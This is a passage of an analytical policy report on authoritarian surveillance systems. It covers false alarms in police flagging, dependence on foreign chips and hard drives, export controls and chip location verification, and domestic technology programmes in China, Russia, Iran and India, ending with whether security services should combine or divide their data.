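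The base rate can change too. If 100,000 of the million people joined an uprising, the original system would flag 99,000 of them and 9,000 others, so about 92% of its flags would be right. False alarms would no longer be the main problem, because the police would have more real opponents than they could arrest.

### When a misled regime arrests more people

False positives restrain a government only if it cares about them or lacks the means to act on every flag. In the imagined city, the police could respond to the 20,000 imitators by detaining all 29,600 people on the list, about 3% of the population, without checking any of them. The camps in Xinjiang show that a determined state can detain people on that scale.

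Anastasopoulos and Lian expect wrongful punishment to cause a backlash, and cite China's abrupt loosening of Covid restrictions in December 2022, shortly after the blank-paper protests. The protests probably mattered, but so did the restrictions' economic cost, and the government kept punishing protesters after loosening the restrictions. In Iran, the failure of cameras to keep people at home did not lead to restraint. It was followed by the killings of January 2026, in which more than 30,000 people may have died.

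Visible mistakes can reduce or increase fear. They can show people that the authorities see less than they pretend to, which may encourage some to resist. But someone who learns that the police arrest harmless people for having the wrong app may delete it, avoid friends who use it and stay away from protests. A foreign intelligence service that planted false suspects in a police database would waste officers' time, but the police might arrest those people before discovering the mistake.

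## Dependence on foreign chips and hardware

Flooding the police with false alarms does little to restrain a government that is willing to arrest everyone its enforcement system flags. But even that government needs cameras, chips and hard drives, and few countries can make all of them. Hostile governments in supplier countries may be able to slow the system's growth or, in theory, switch parts of it off.

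### American parts in Chinese police systems

The most detailed evidence concerns China. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) describes an Associated Press investigation that found American technology in nearly every part of the country's surveillance apparatus. The investigation began with leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Shanghai company that had been licensed to sell IBM's police software. Reporters also had more than 4,000 procurement bids, according to the AP's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*.

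*AI accelerators* are chips built for the huge number of simple calculations that a model performs. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Nvidia and Intel, which makes general-purpose processors, helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the United States imposed sanctions. In 2022 Nvidia posted that the walk-recognition company Watrix was a customer, but it told the Associated Press that the relationship had ended. Procurement records show that Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to Chinese policing.

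China also depends on foreign companies for hard drives. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Japan's Toshiba make them in large numbers. In 2022, Seagate advertised hard drives as "tailor made" for AI video systems that would help police "control key persons". China depends less on others for image sensors, the chips that turn light into a picture. Sony leads the world market, but Chinese companies make many of the sensors in ordinary security cameras.

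Chipmaking equipment is harder to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China. Chinese factories have therefore had to make advanced chips with older equipment, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

A procurement bid shows that a police office asked for an Nvidia chip, but not that the chip arrived, still works or connects to a network. Bids also seldom give the chip's firmware version, which affects whether anyone can break in. A component's presence is therefore not evidence that its maker, or the maker's government, can exploit it. For example, a Seagate drive in an isolated police network can store video for years without giving Seagate any way to watch it.

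### Denying, withholding and disabling

| Leverage | Speed | Reach | Effect on installed equipment | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying new supply | Months to years | Buyers covered by the controls, except those who smuggle | None at first | Strong |
| Withholding repairs and updates | Days for chipmaking machines, often years for cameras | Equipment that needs the supplier's parts, engineers or software | Gradual failure and unrepaired security flaws | Several cases |
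| Secretly controlling or disabling devices | Possibly minutes | Devices that share a weakness and can receive a signal | Immediate | No known case involving AI chips |

Camera chips are a good test of what cutting off supply does. HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei, had an estimated 60% of the world market for surveillance-camera chips in 2018. American sanctions then cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips, and HiSilicon's share fell to 3.9% by 2021, Reuters reported in 2023. Cameras already installed kept working, and camera makers found other suppliers. By 2023 HiSilicon was selling camera chips again.

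Moscow police kept using their face-recognition system to detain protesters after a similar loss. Reuters found that the system used Nvidia and Intel chips, which both companies stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Equipment wears out slowly. If a city has 100,000 cameras, 5% of them fail each year and it can't buy any more, about 77,000 will still work after five years.

Withholding service can affect complicated machines faster. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence, and within days American toolmakers began withdrawing their engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. Police servers need less servicing than chip-making tools. Kang reports that maintenance contracts for IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products are still ubiquitous in Chinese policing, but are often with third parties. Third-party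 technicians can replace a broken part from stock without American permission, though they can't write a security update for Oracle's software.

Secret control is the most powerful of these tools and the hardest to prepare. Someone has to plant or find a weakness, keep it working through later updates and get a signal to the device, which may be on an isolated network. A US National Security Agency (NSA) document published by journalists in 2014 described opening shipments of network equipment bound for selected customers and adding hidden implants. A switch built into every chip a company sells would be harder to hide than implants in selected shipments, because thousands of other customers might discover it. Using such a switch openly would also give every foreign buyer a reason to stop buying from the company.

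These methods can also interfere with one another. If a government stops its companies from selling chips to a rival, it loses future chances to tamper with those chips. Withdrawing the companies' engineers also ends the access those engineers had.

### Running a model on old chips

Controls on advanced chips affect training AI models more than running them. Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Processing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N* operations.

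Suppose a police ministry wants a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, to read 50,000 informers' reports a day. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need almost 27 years to train the model, so finishing in a month would take about 320 of them. If each report has 1,000 tokens, a single chip could read the day's reports in about two hours. The ministry can also skip the training by downloading an open-weight model.

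Training also requires very fast connections between chips, because they must constantly exchange results. The reports don't depend on one another, so the ministry could divide them among older chips in different police stations.

Video takes much more computing power. If one chip can analyse 50 camera feeds at once, a city with 100,000 cameras needs 2,000 chips to analyse them all. Cutting off the supply of chips therefore limits live analysis of a whole city, or the kind of large-scale prediction that Geedge was exploring, more than it limits matching a suspect's face to a list.

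### Nvidia's exports to China

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began deciding case by case whether to allow exports of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

China then kept most of the chips out. The first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to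 China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

Tang and Tran had argued in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train leading models in the short term without changing China's drive to replace American chips. Beijing's restrictions support the second claim, and an American threat to withhold H200s has little force while China is refusing most of them.

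Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule on this that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading existing controls through third countries.

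Closing this route mainly affects training. A company that has already trained a model in Malaysia can copy it to China and run it there on whatever chips it has.

### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China. The American government restricted those sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Kang reports that twenty former American officials and security experts objected that the chips would end up with Chinese military and intelligence services regardless of who bought them. Members of Congress had also proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported AI chips are.

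That same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and devices. The ministry said a maker could use particular signals to switch on cameras and microphones or collect data, according to Chinascope's summary, *China’s Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech ‘Backdoors’*. It also listed remote maintenance and updates as risks, and urged organisations with classified information to buy domestic chips.

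On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chip. It cited the American proposals for tracking chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and that adding such features would help hackers.

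Outsiders can't search every circuit and line of software in a modern chip, so Nvidia's denial can't settle the question. But the regulator could have published a test for others to repeat, and the accusation suited a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The NSA's past tampering makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove this claim.

The regulator also treated locating a chip as nearly the same thing as controlling it. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that takes two milliseconds must have come from within 200 km. If a smuggler moved the chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler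 could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but would have to steal its key to make it seem nearer.

This exchange doesn't let the server read the chip's data or turn the chip off, but other designs could go further. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that existing methods can restrict where a chip is used, a capability much closer to what Beijing says it fears.

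### Where location verification stands

The Chip Security Act was still under negotiation in November 2026 as a possible part of the annual defence bill. The House of Representatives and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), and Congress was expected to release the final text in December.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company warned of an inspection could move the evidence first. The requirement would apply to chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, so it would not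 cover a chip that stays in a Chinese police server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bill as covering high-performance AI chips, which leaves out most of the parts in an ordinary camera network.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared ways of locating chips, and one of them told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all their criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or a Chinese one.

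The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying NBC, reports that three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill make location technology.

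Nvidia has since adopted some tracking by contract. On 30 November it said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify a chip's location. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia can use it to monitor customers who cooperate, but a smuggler can leave it off. On 3 December, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee demanded that advanced chips stop reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

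### Resale and smuggling

Smugglers have evaded export controls on a large scale. Tavenner cites an estimate that they took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it is extrapolated from the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists had found. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

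In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik. Another inquiry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Singapore investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone elsewhere, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia hadn't known, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

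AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The report doesn't establish that any of them went to the police.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that American investigators have hidden location trackers in some AI chip shipments. The trackers helped them follow particular deliveries and were not built into the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has very limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and it has most reason to pursue large shipments. The hypothetical ministry that needs only one chip to read its reports could smuggle it in a suitcase.

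### Old and pirated equipment

Sanctions can also make a country's existing equipment easier to hack. When Microsoft releases a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions of Windows to find the flaw that it repairs. Computers without the update are then in more danger than before. Owners of pirated copies may turn updates off to avoid detection, and the programs that fake a licence may contain malicious software. The makers of older devices may have stopped writing updates for them.

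Buying through intermediaries is also risky because the buyer often can't check with the manufacturer that the goods are genuine. In 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded after Israeli intelligence had put explosives in them and sold them through front companies. A police force that buys smuggled servers similarly risks receiving altered equipment.

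The pirated copies of Windows common in Iran make the country easier to hack, as SecurityWeek noted, but such weaknesses also arise without sanctions. Shanghai's police ran their database on outdated software that they could easily have replaced.

A government that withholds updates also gains no exclusive advantage, because criminals and rival intelligence services can exploit the same unpatched flaws.

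## Replacing foreign technology with domestic technology

A government that distrusts foreign chips, updates and engineers can try to do without them. *Indigenization* is a state programme to replace foreign hardware, software and AI models with domestic ones, and China, Russia and Iran have each pursued one for more than a decade. The governments' replacement targets are much easier to find than evidence of which technology their offices use, and hardly any of that evidence covers the police.

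### China's lists and deadlines

China calls its campaign Xinchuang, loosely "IT innovation". President Xi Jinping's resolve grew after 2013, when the former American contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the United States had hacked Chinese phone communications, universities and companies, according to *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* (Lin, 2024). Guidelines require government agencies above the township level to give priority to "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, and the industry ministry publishes lists of what qualifies. Every product on the lists comes from a Chinese company, Verdict reports. The guidelines presumably apply to police bureaus too.

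A secret order, Document 79, extended the campaign to state-owned companies in September 2022. Lin's sources said officials and executives could look at it but not copy it. It reportedly gave companies in finance, energy and other sectors until 2027 to replace their foreign software, and required quarterly progress reports. The published text, SASAC's *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022), contains nothing about removing foreign software. The 2027 deadline therefore depends on press reports about a version that outsiders haven't seen.

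Purchasing records point to a shift toward domestic technology. In 2018 the customs office in Ningbo wanted servers from brands such as Dell, with Intel processors. Five years later it asked for Chinese servers with Huawei chips. Chinese companies took more than half of the country's database market for the first time in 2022. But tenders and sales figures don't show how many old machines are still running. Some state companies delayed replacing products essential to their core business because they doubted that the Chinese ones were stable enough. The police seem to be in a similar position, since the Associated Press found in 2025 that American chips and maintenance contracts were still common in Chinese policing.

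Beijing has since added bans. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security only urged organisations with classified information to use "autonomous and controllable" chips and operating systems, according to Chinascope. Two sources told Reuters that by November 2025, new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025).

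In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. The Edge Singapore reports that a written directive set a deadline of mid-2026. Reuters could not establish how many companies received the order, according to Aaj TV's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). Security software is an understandable target because it inspects files and traffic throughout a network and often sends suspicious samples to its maker.

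China still can't make all the technology it needs. Its industry plan for 2026 to 2030, published in September, gives top priority to "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits", according to *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (People's Daily Online, 2026). *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies have been buying more domestic chips, but partly under direct pressure from Beijing.

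### Russia's moving deadlines

Russia calls its programme import substitution. On 16 November 2015, Government Resolution 1236 restricted foreign software in state purchasing and created a register of Russian programs. In March 2022, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree 166, which covers critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. The decree banned foreign software on the most important state-run systems from the start of 2025. B1's *Software localization drivers* (2024) explains the background to the decree.

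That deadline passed without a full switch, according to www1.ru's *Critical infrastructure enterprises failed to switch to domestic software* (2025). In November 2025 the government's new deadline was 1 November 2028, with possible extensions. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, wanted annual fines based on turnover to stop big companies from "sitting it out", www1.ru reported. By April 2026 the deadline for important facilities was 1 January 2030, according to ibtrans.ru (2026).

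The official results look better than these delays suggest. *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software* (Aris, 2026) gives the government's figures. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua cites a forecast by a Russian association of software developers. *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes a study by the technology company K2Tech.

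| What the figure counts | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Russian share of software in regional governments, end of 2025 | 68.72% (target 63.38%) | Government, in Aris |
| Russian share in federal bodies and state companies, end of 2025 | 76.29% (target 74%) | Government, in Aris |
| Organisations in key sectors that had moved their main systems to Russian software, end of 2025 | 51.1% | Government, in Aris |
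| Critical-infrastructure companies expected to have switched by the end of 2025 | 40–45% | Developers' association, in dev.ua |
| Companies in key sectors still using foreign backup software, March 2026 | About 70% | K2Tech, in The Moscow Times |

All of these figures could be right. A ministry that replaces 76 of its 100 programs can report 76%, even if the other 24 include the database that everything else relies on. K2Tech's Mikhail Kostsov said companies often keep foreign backup systems for their most critical operations and use Russian ones for less sensitive work. Backup systems hold copies of an organisation's data, so one flaw there could be more useful to an intruder than flaws in dozens of word processors.

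Russia's auditors found that the state could not measure its progress properly. In a report approved in November 2024, the Accounts Chamber noted that the government had missed its deadlines for approving a method of measuring "technological sovereignty" and the related targets. For some goods, nobody had matched the customs codes to the codes for Russian products, so the auditors could not tell how far domestic goods had replaced imports. The chamber also found that prices in state bodies' contracts for identical software sometimes differed by a factor of two or more, according to www1.ru's *Accounts Chamber Finds Hole in Public Software Procurement* (2026).

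Hardware appears to be further behind. In July 2026 the Russian government cut its 2030 target for the Russian share of equipment in government projects from 80% to 58.7%, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia Has Officially Admitted the Failure of Its “Electronic Sovereignty” Initiative* (2026). The same bulletin describes Russia's Irtysh processors as near copies of Chinese Loongson chips. Another bulletin from the agency, *Russian Businesses Have Acknowledged the Failure of Import Substitution* (2026), describes sellers who assemble goods from foreign parts and declare them Russian. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to stress Russian failures, but the auditors' complaints make it plausible that some of the replacement exists only on paper.

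Putin also wants Russian language models in every institution, including the armed forces. Yet Russian developers have built software for military drones on foreign open models, including America's LLaMA, China's Qwen and France's Mistral, according to Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces*. Any hidden behaviour in those models would carry over into the drone software. Moscow's face-recognition system has also used foreign technology, running Russian software on American chips.

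### Iran's National Information Network

Iran set out to build a domestic network that most Iranians could use instead of the global internet. This National Information Network hosts Iranian banks, government services and apps so that they can keep working when the state cuts foreign connections. The development plan for 2011 to 2015 called for data centres "completely undetectable and impenetrable by foreign sources", according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *The National Information Network (National Internet)*. The government postponed completion many times. Another plan, approved in October 2020, set a 2025 deadline and ordered a domestic search engine, browser, email service and messenger, as well as a secure operating system for phones (Filter Watch's *National Information Network Macro-Plan and Architecture Resolution*).

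Iran's domestic network kept local banking, apps and government services running in November 2019 while the state cut off the global internet during protests, according to ARTICLE 19 (2020). But in January 2026 the authorities restricted the domestic network as well, according to *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026). Protesters can also organise on a domestic network, so a government that fears them may not want to leave it running.

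Iran imposed an 88-day internet blackout after the war began on 28 February 2026, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). Access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, SBS reports. An employee of a ride-hailing company said that it could carry out only about 5% of its operations on the domestic network, according to Tehran Bureau. The government eventually introduced "Internet Pro", a scheme that gave businesses and technology workers controlled access to the global internet, ThePrint reports.

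The fact-checking service Factnameh put the economic loss at about $40 million a day. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) explains that Factnameh multiplied Iran's daily output of about $1,016 million by the digital economy's share of 4%. This exaggerates the loss by assuming that the entire digital economy stops, but it also leaves out shops and factories that need the internet. According to Iran International, the digital economy's share may be 5% or 6%, which would raise the estimate to $51 million or $61 million a day. At $40 million a day, the 88 days cost about $3.5 billion.

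Iran's authorities claimed that the blackout prevented cyberattacks and protected officials from assassination. Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the country's Supreme Council of Cyberspace, disagreed, pointing out in RFE/RL's *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* that some of the worst cyberattacks happened during shutdowns and that scores of officials died anyway. The blackout may still have prevented some attacks, since nobody knows how many would otherwise have succeeded. But a spy already inside a camera network may need only one working connection, and the state kept some for its own use.

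Ordinary blocking also weakens security. In September 2026 Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering undermined the state's control over security because so many people used tools to get around the filters, and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars. According to Vesti.az, the authorities had by then restored international access to its earlier level. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reports that lawmakers nevertheless received a new bill to tighten the restrictions.

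Russia has also begun to experiment with isolation. In March 2026 it cut mobile internet in central Moscow for nearly three weeks, leaving only approved sites available. This cost local businesses up to 1 billion roubles (£9.4 million) a day, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026). Officials cited security, probably meaning Ukrainian drones that navigate by mobile signals. Global Voices reports that a later attempt to block VPNs stopped half of Russia's internet services, including banking apps. Isolating a single sensitive system, as the Kremlin tried to do with the cameras that protect Putin, is far cheaper than disconnecting a city.

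### What changes when the supplier is domestic

Domestic technology protects best against access that a foreign seller planned in advance. If a Chinese police server has a Chinese processor, operating system and database, no American company sends it updates and no American engineer logs in to repair it. The US government can't order the supplier to withdraw its service. Secretly buying the supplier, as the CIA and the BND did with Crypto AG, would also be much harder.

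Replacing foreign technology with domestic technology does little about carelessness, which left the Shanghai police database and the Zhangjiakou dashboard open to anyone who found them. The Ministry of State Security has found similar faults. After a citizen's complaint, it discovered that one city's flood-monitoring cameras also showed a coastguard pier and other sensitive sites, and that the system's servers were poorly managed. It also warned more generally about unencrypted video and poorly separated networks, according to Security Today's *China’s spy agency warns of security threats from surveillance camera network flaws*.

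Insiders remain a danger when the technology is domestic. Geedge is a Chinese company, and its files still leaked. A ruler who fears a coup may have more to fear from domestic engineers than from foreign ones, because domestic engineers are more likely to care who governs the country. Russian officials don't fully trust domestic products. Some senior officials reportedly keep the state-backed messenger MAX on a separate phone, since many people believe the FSB monitors it.

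Many domestic products contain foreign code. UOS, a Chinese alternative to Windows, is a version of Linux, a free operating system that programmers around the world maintain. Anyone can inspect Linux, but a flaw in its shared code affects Chinese and foreign computers alike. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered that someone had planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many versions of Linux include.

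China's industry ministry wants a domestic open-source ecosystem with its own security rules, according to ChinaTechNews' *Open-Source Autonomy for Software Frameworks is China's Goal for Overcoming Global Blockades* (2026). Chinese programmers could then fix code without waiting for foreign developers. But if they maintained a separate version, it would lack foreign fixes until someone copied them over.

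Software that few outsiders use gets less scrutiny. Suppose each independent researcher who studies a program has a 2% chance of finding and reporting a particular flaw within a year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 87% with 100 researchers, but only about 18% with ten. A hostile intelligence service will keep looking however few people use the software. Obscurity gives the owner some protection, since attackers may struggle to get a copy to study and most criminals won't bother. China also has far more programmers than Iran does to make up for the lost foreign scrutiny. However, its lists of approved products steer many offices towards the same few programs, so one flaw could give an attacker access to all of those offices.

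Domestic products may be worse than foreign ones. A Chinese official recalled that in 2016 it took a whole day to open and close a spreadsheet on KylinOS, a Chinese operating system. Lin reports that the official compared the latest version to Windows 7, which Microsoft released in 2009. Officers who find the approved software unusable may put files on their own phones or use a foreign program without permission, which gives intruders another way in.

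### India's camera rules

Democracies also restrict foreign surveillance equipment. Since 1 April 2026, India has banned the sale of internet-connected security cameras that lack a certificate from a government testing body. Manufacturers must disclose where the main chip comes from, and laboratories check whether outsiders can control the camera remotely, according to The Pioneer's *CCTV norms tightened, Chinese companies hit*. The tests also cover encryption and tampering, and some include simulated cyberattacks, Electronics For You reports.

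The tests apply to every manufacturer, but traders said no Chinese company had passed, according to The Week's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026). India introduced the rules in April 2024, long before the hacking of Tehran's cameras became public, although The Irish Times presents India's deadline as part of the reaction to the hack.

Testing each device lets India catch ordinary flaws as well as deliberate backdoors, which it couldn't do with a list that admits products mainly because they are domestic. But the new rules don't address weak passwords, and they allow cameras that are already installed to stay. Delhi, for example, will replace its cameras from the Chinese company Hikvision only gradually.

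The rules also offer limited protection against spies who install their own cameras. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) mentions allegations that Pakistan's intelligence service used cheap solar-powered Chinese cameras to spy in northern India. A sales ban makes those models harder to buy, but a spy could use an Indian camera instead.

The European Commission proposed in January 2026 to limit Chinese equipment in 18 critical sectors. A study by KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU put the cost at €367.8 billion over five years, according to Aris. The chamber represents Chinese companies that would lose business, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

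### Exchanging one foreign supplier for another

According to Abhishek in *Hikvision and Dahua to Face Market Ban in India*, Indian camera brands responded to the new rules by switching from Chinese to Taiwanese parts. They still depend on foreign suppliers, but the change makes sense if Taiwan has less reason than China to spy on India.

China can replace more foreign technology than smaller countries can because of its size. Suppose an operating system costs $1 billion a year to write, test and repair, however many people use it. That comes to $10 a computer if the country has 100 million computers, $200 if it has 5 million, and $5,000 if it has 200,000. Having more users also brings in more complaints, which help developers improve the product.

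Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said in May 2026 that copying China's domestic internet was "in no way feasible", because the Chinese model depends on more than a billion people and a vast digital market. An expert told DW that Iran also lacks strong search engines, cloud systems and social platforms of its own. Sarafraz says Iran has instead imported Chinese hardware to restrict access to the global internet permanently. This would leave Iran dependent on foreign equipment for a network that was supposed to be impenetrable to outsiders.

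Even Russia, which has a much stronger software industry, has shifted some of its dependence from Western to Asian suppliers, according to the Ukrainian agency's *Russia Has Officially Failed Its Plan for Technological Independence* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024) had already described Russia's technological entanglement with China.

A small authoritarian state may still gain from the exchange. If it expects an American or Israeli attack, Chinese equipment can be the safer choice even if Beijing reads everything on it, because Beijing has less reason to help overthrow the government. The state could also test equipment before buying it, as India does, or maintain its own version of open-source software. Both require skilled engineers, and governments such as Myanmar's turned to Geedge partly because they had too few.

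## Studies of integrated and divided security services

A police force must decide how much of its data to combine. A fusion platform can find connections that are hard to see in separate files, but it may also let one intruder or disloyal administrator reach everything. Long before computers, rulers faced a similar choice between a single strong secret police force and several that watched each other.

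### What a ruler gains and risks by joining files

The rule about borrowed cars in Xinjiang depends on combining records. Human Rights Watch found that IJOP compares a car's registered owner with the person who buys petrol for it. Since July 2016, drivers in the region have had to swipe their identity cards at petrol stations. Only by using both records can the system detect that a man is driving his cousin's car. Combining records also helps ordinary detectives. *Behind the Golden Shield*, from the Jamestown Foundation, explains that Chinese police analysts combine reports from different branches to find "hidden" links between crimes.

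Suppose a police force has ten files of equal size. It can merge them into one store with a 10% chance of a breach each year, or keep them in ten separate stores that each have the same 10% chance.

| Design | Average share of data lost per year | Chance of some breach in a year | Chance of losing everything in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged store | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten stores with independent risks | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
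| Ten stores with about half their risk in common | 10% | 45% | 5% |

The average loss is the same in every row. A ruler who could survive losing one file but not all ten should store the files separately. One who fears the embarrassment of any leak might prefer the merged store, which has no breach in nine years out of ten.

The third row, which is the most realistic, assumes a 5% chance each year that a single weakness, such as a password or software flaw shared by all ten stores, opens them all. The rest of each store's risk is independent. Total loss then happens about once in 20 years, so separate stores give much less protection than in the second row.

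Merged records are also worth more to a thief. A spy who wants to know which officials stay at the same hotels as foreign diplomats needs both a staff list and the hotel records. A breach of the merged store, which happens in 10% of years, yields both. If the files are stored separately, each with an independent 10% risk, the chance of losing both in the same year is only 1%. But a spy can steal them in different years, because old hotel records still show who met whom. Over ten years, the chance of obtaining both is about 42% with separate files and 65% with the merged store.

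The yearly risk may also differ between the designs. Suppose 10,000 officers have logins and each has a one in 10,000 chance of selling records each year. If every login opens every file, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person with access to a particular file will sell records that year. If each login opens only one of the ten files, the chance is about 10%. China has a thriving black market in official data, according to MERICS. MLex's *China's Sichuan police target data theft, AI abuse in nationwide crackdown* (2026) reports that police in Sichuan province disclosed ten cases of personal-data abuse in 2026. Some involved leaks by insiders, who were not necessarily police officers.

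On the other hand, a ministry with few good engineers may protect one database better than ten. Careless local offices left databases open in Shanghai and Zhangjiakou. If a skilled central team could cut the yearly risk of a breach to 2%, merging the files would reduce the average loss by four-fifths, although any breach would then expose all of them.

### Rulers who divide their secret police

*Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, describes a "coercive dilemma". A ruler who fears a coup does best with several competing services, staffed from a narrow and trusted part of society, so that no security chief can seize power alone. Against a popular uprising, one coordinated service that recruits widely works better, because its officers and informers hear what ordinary people are saying. Greitens finds that rulers choose according to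 the threat they consider greater when they take power.

Whether security services are divided or unified affects how much violence they use. Divided, socially exclusive services gather poorer intelligence, so they can't identify opponents early, and their agents have social and material reasons to escalate. Unified services with wide networks, such as East Germany's Stasi, rely more on surveillance and intimidation. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a divided system of four intelligence and security agencies, alongside four military forces, with nobody coordinating them.

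Chile's dictatorship had both arrangements at different times. Until 1977 its secret police operated alongside the army, navy, air force and national police, with no authority coordinating them. After that, a new agency worked under a coordinating authority. Greitens notes that violence was high in the regime's early years and later fell, as her theory predicts. It might have fallen anyway, because by 1977 the regime had killed, jailed or exiled many of its opponents.

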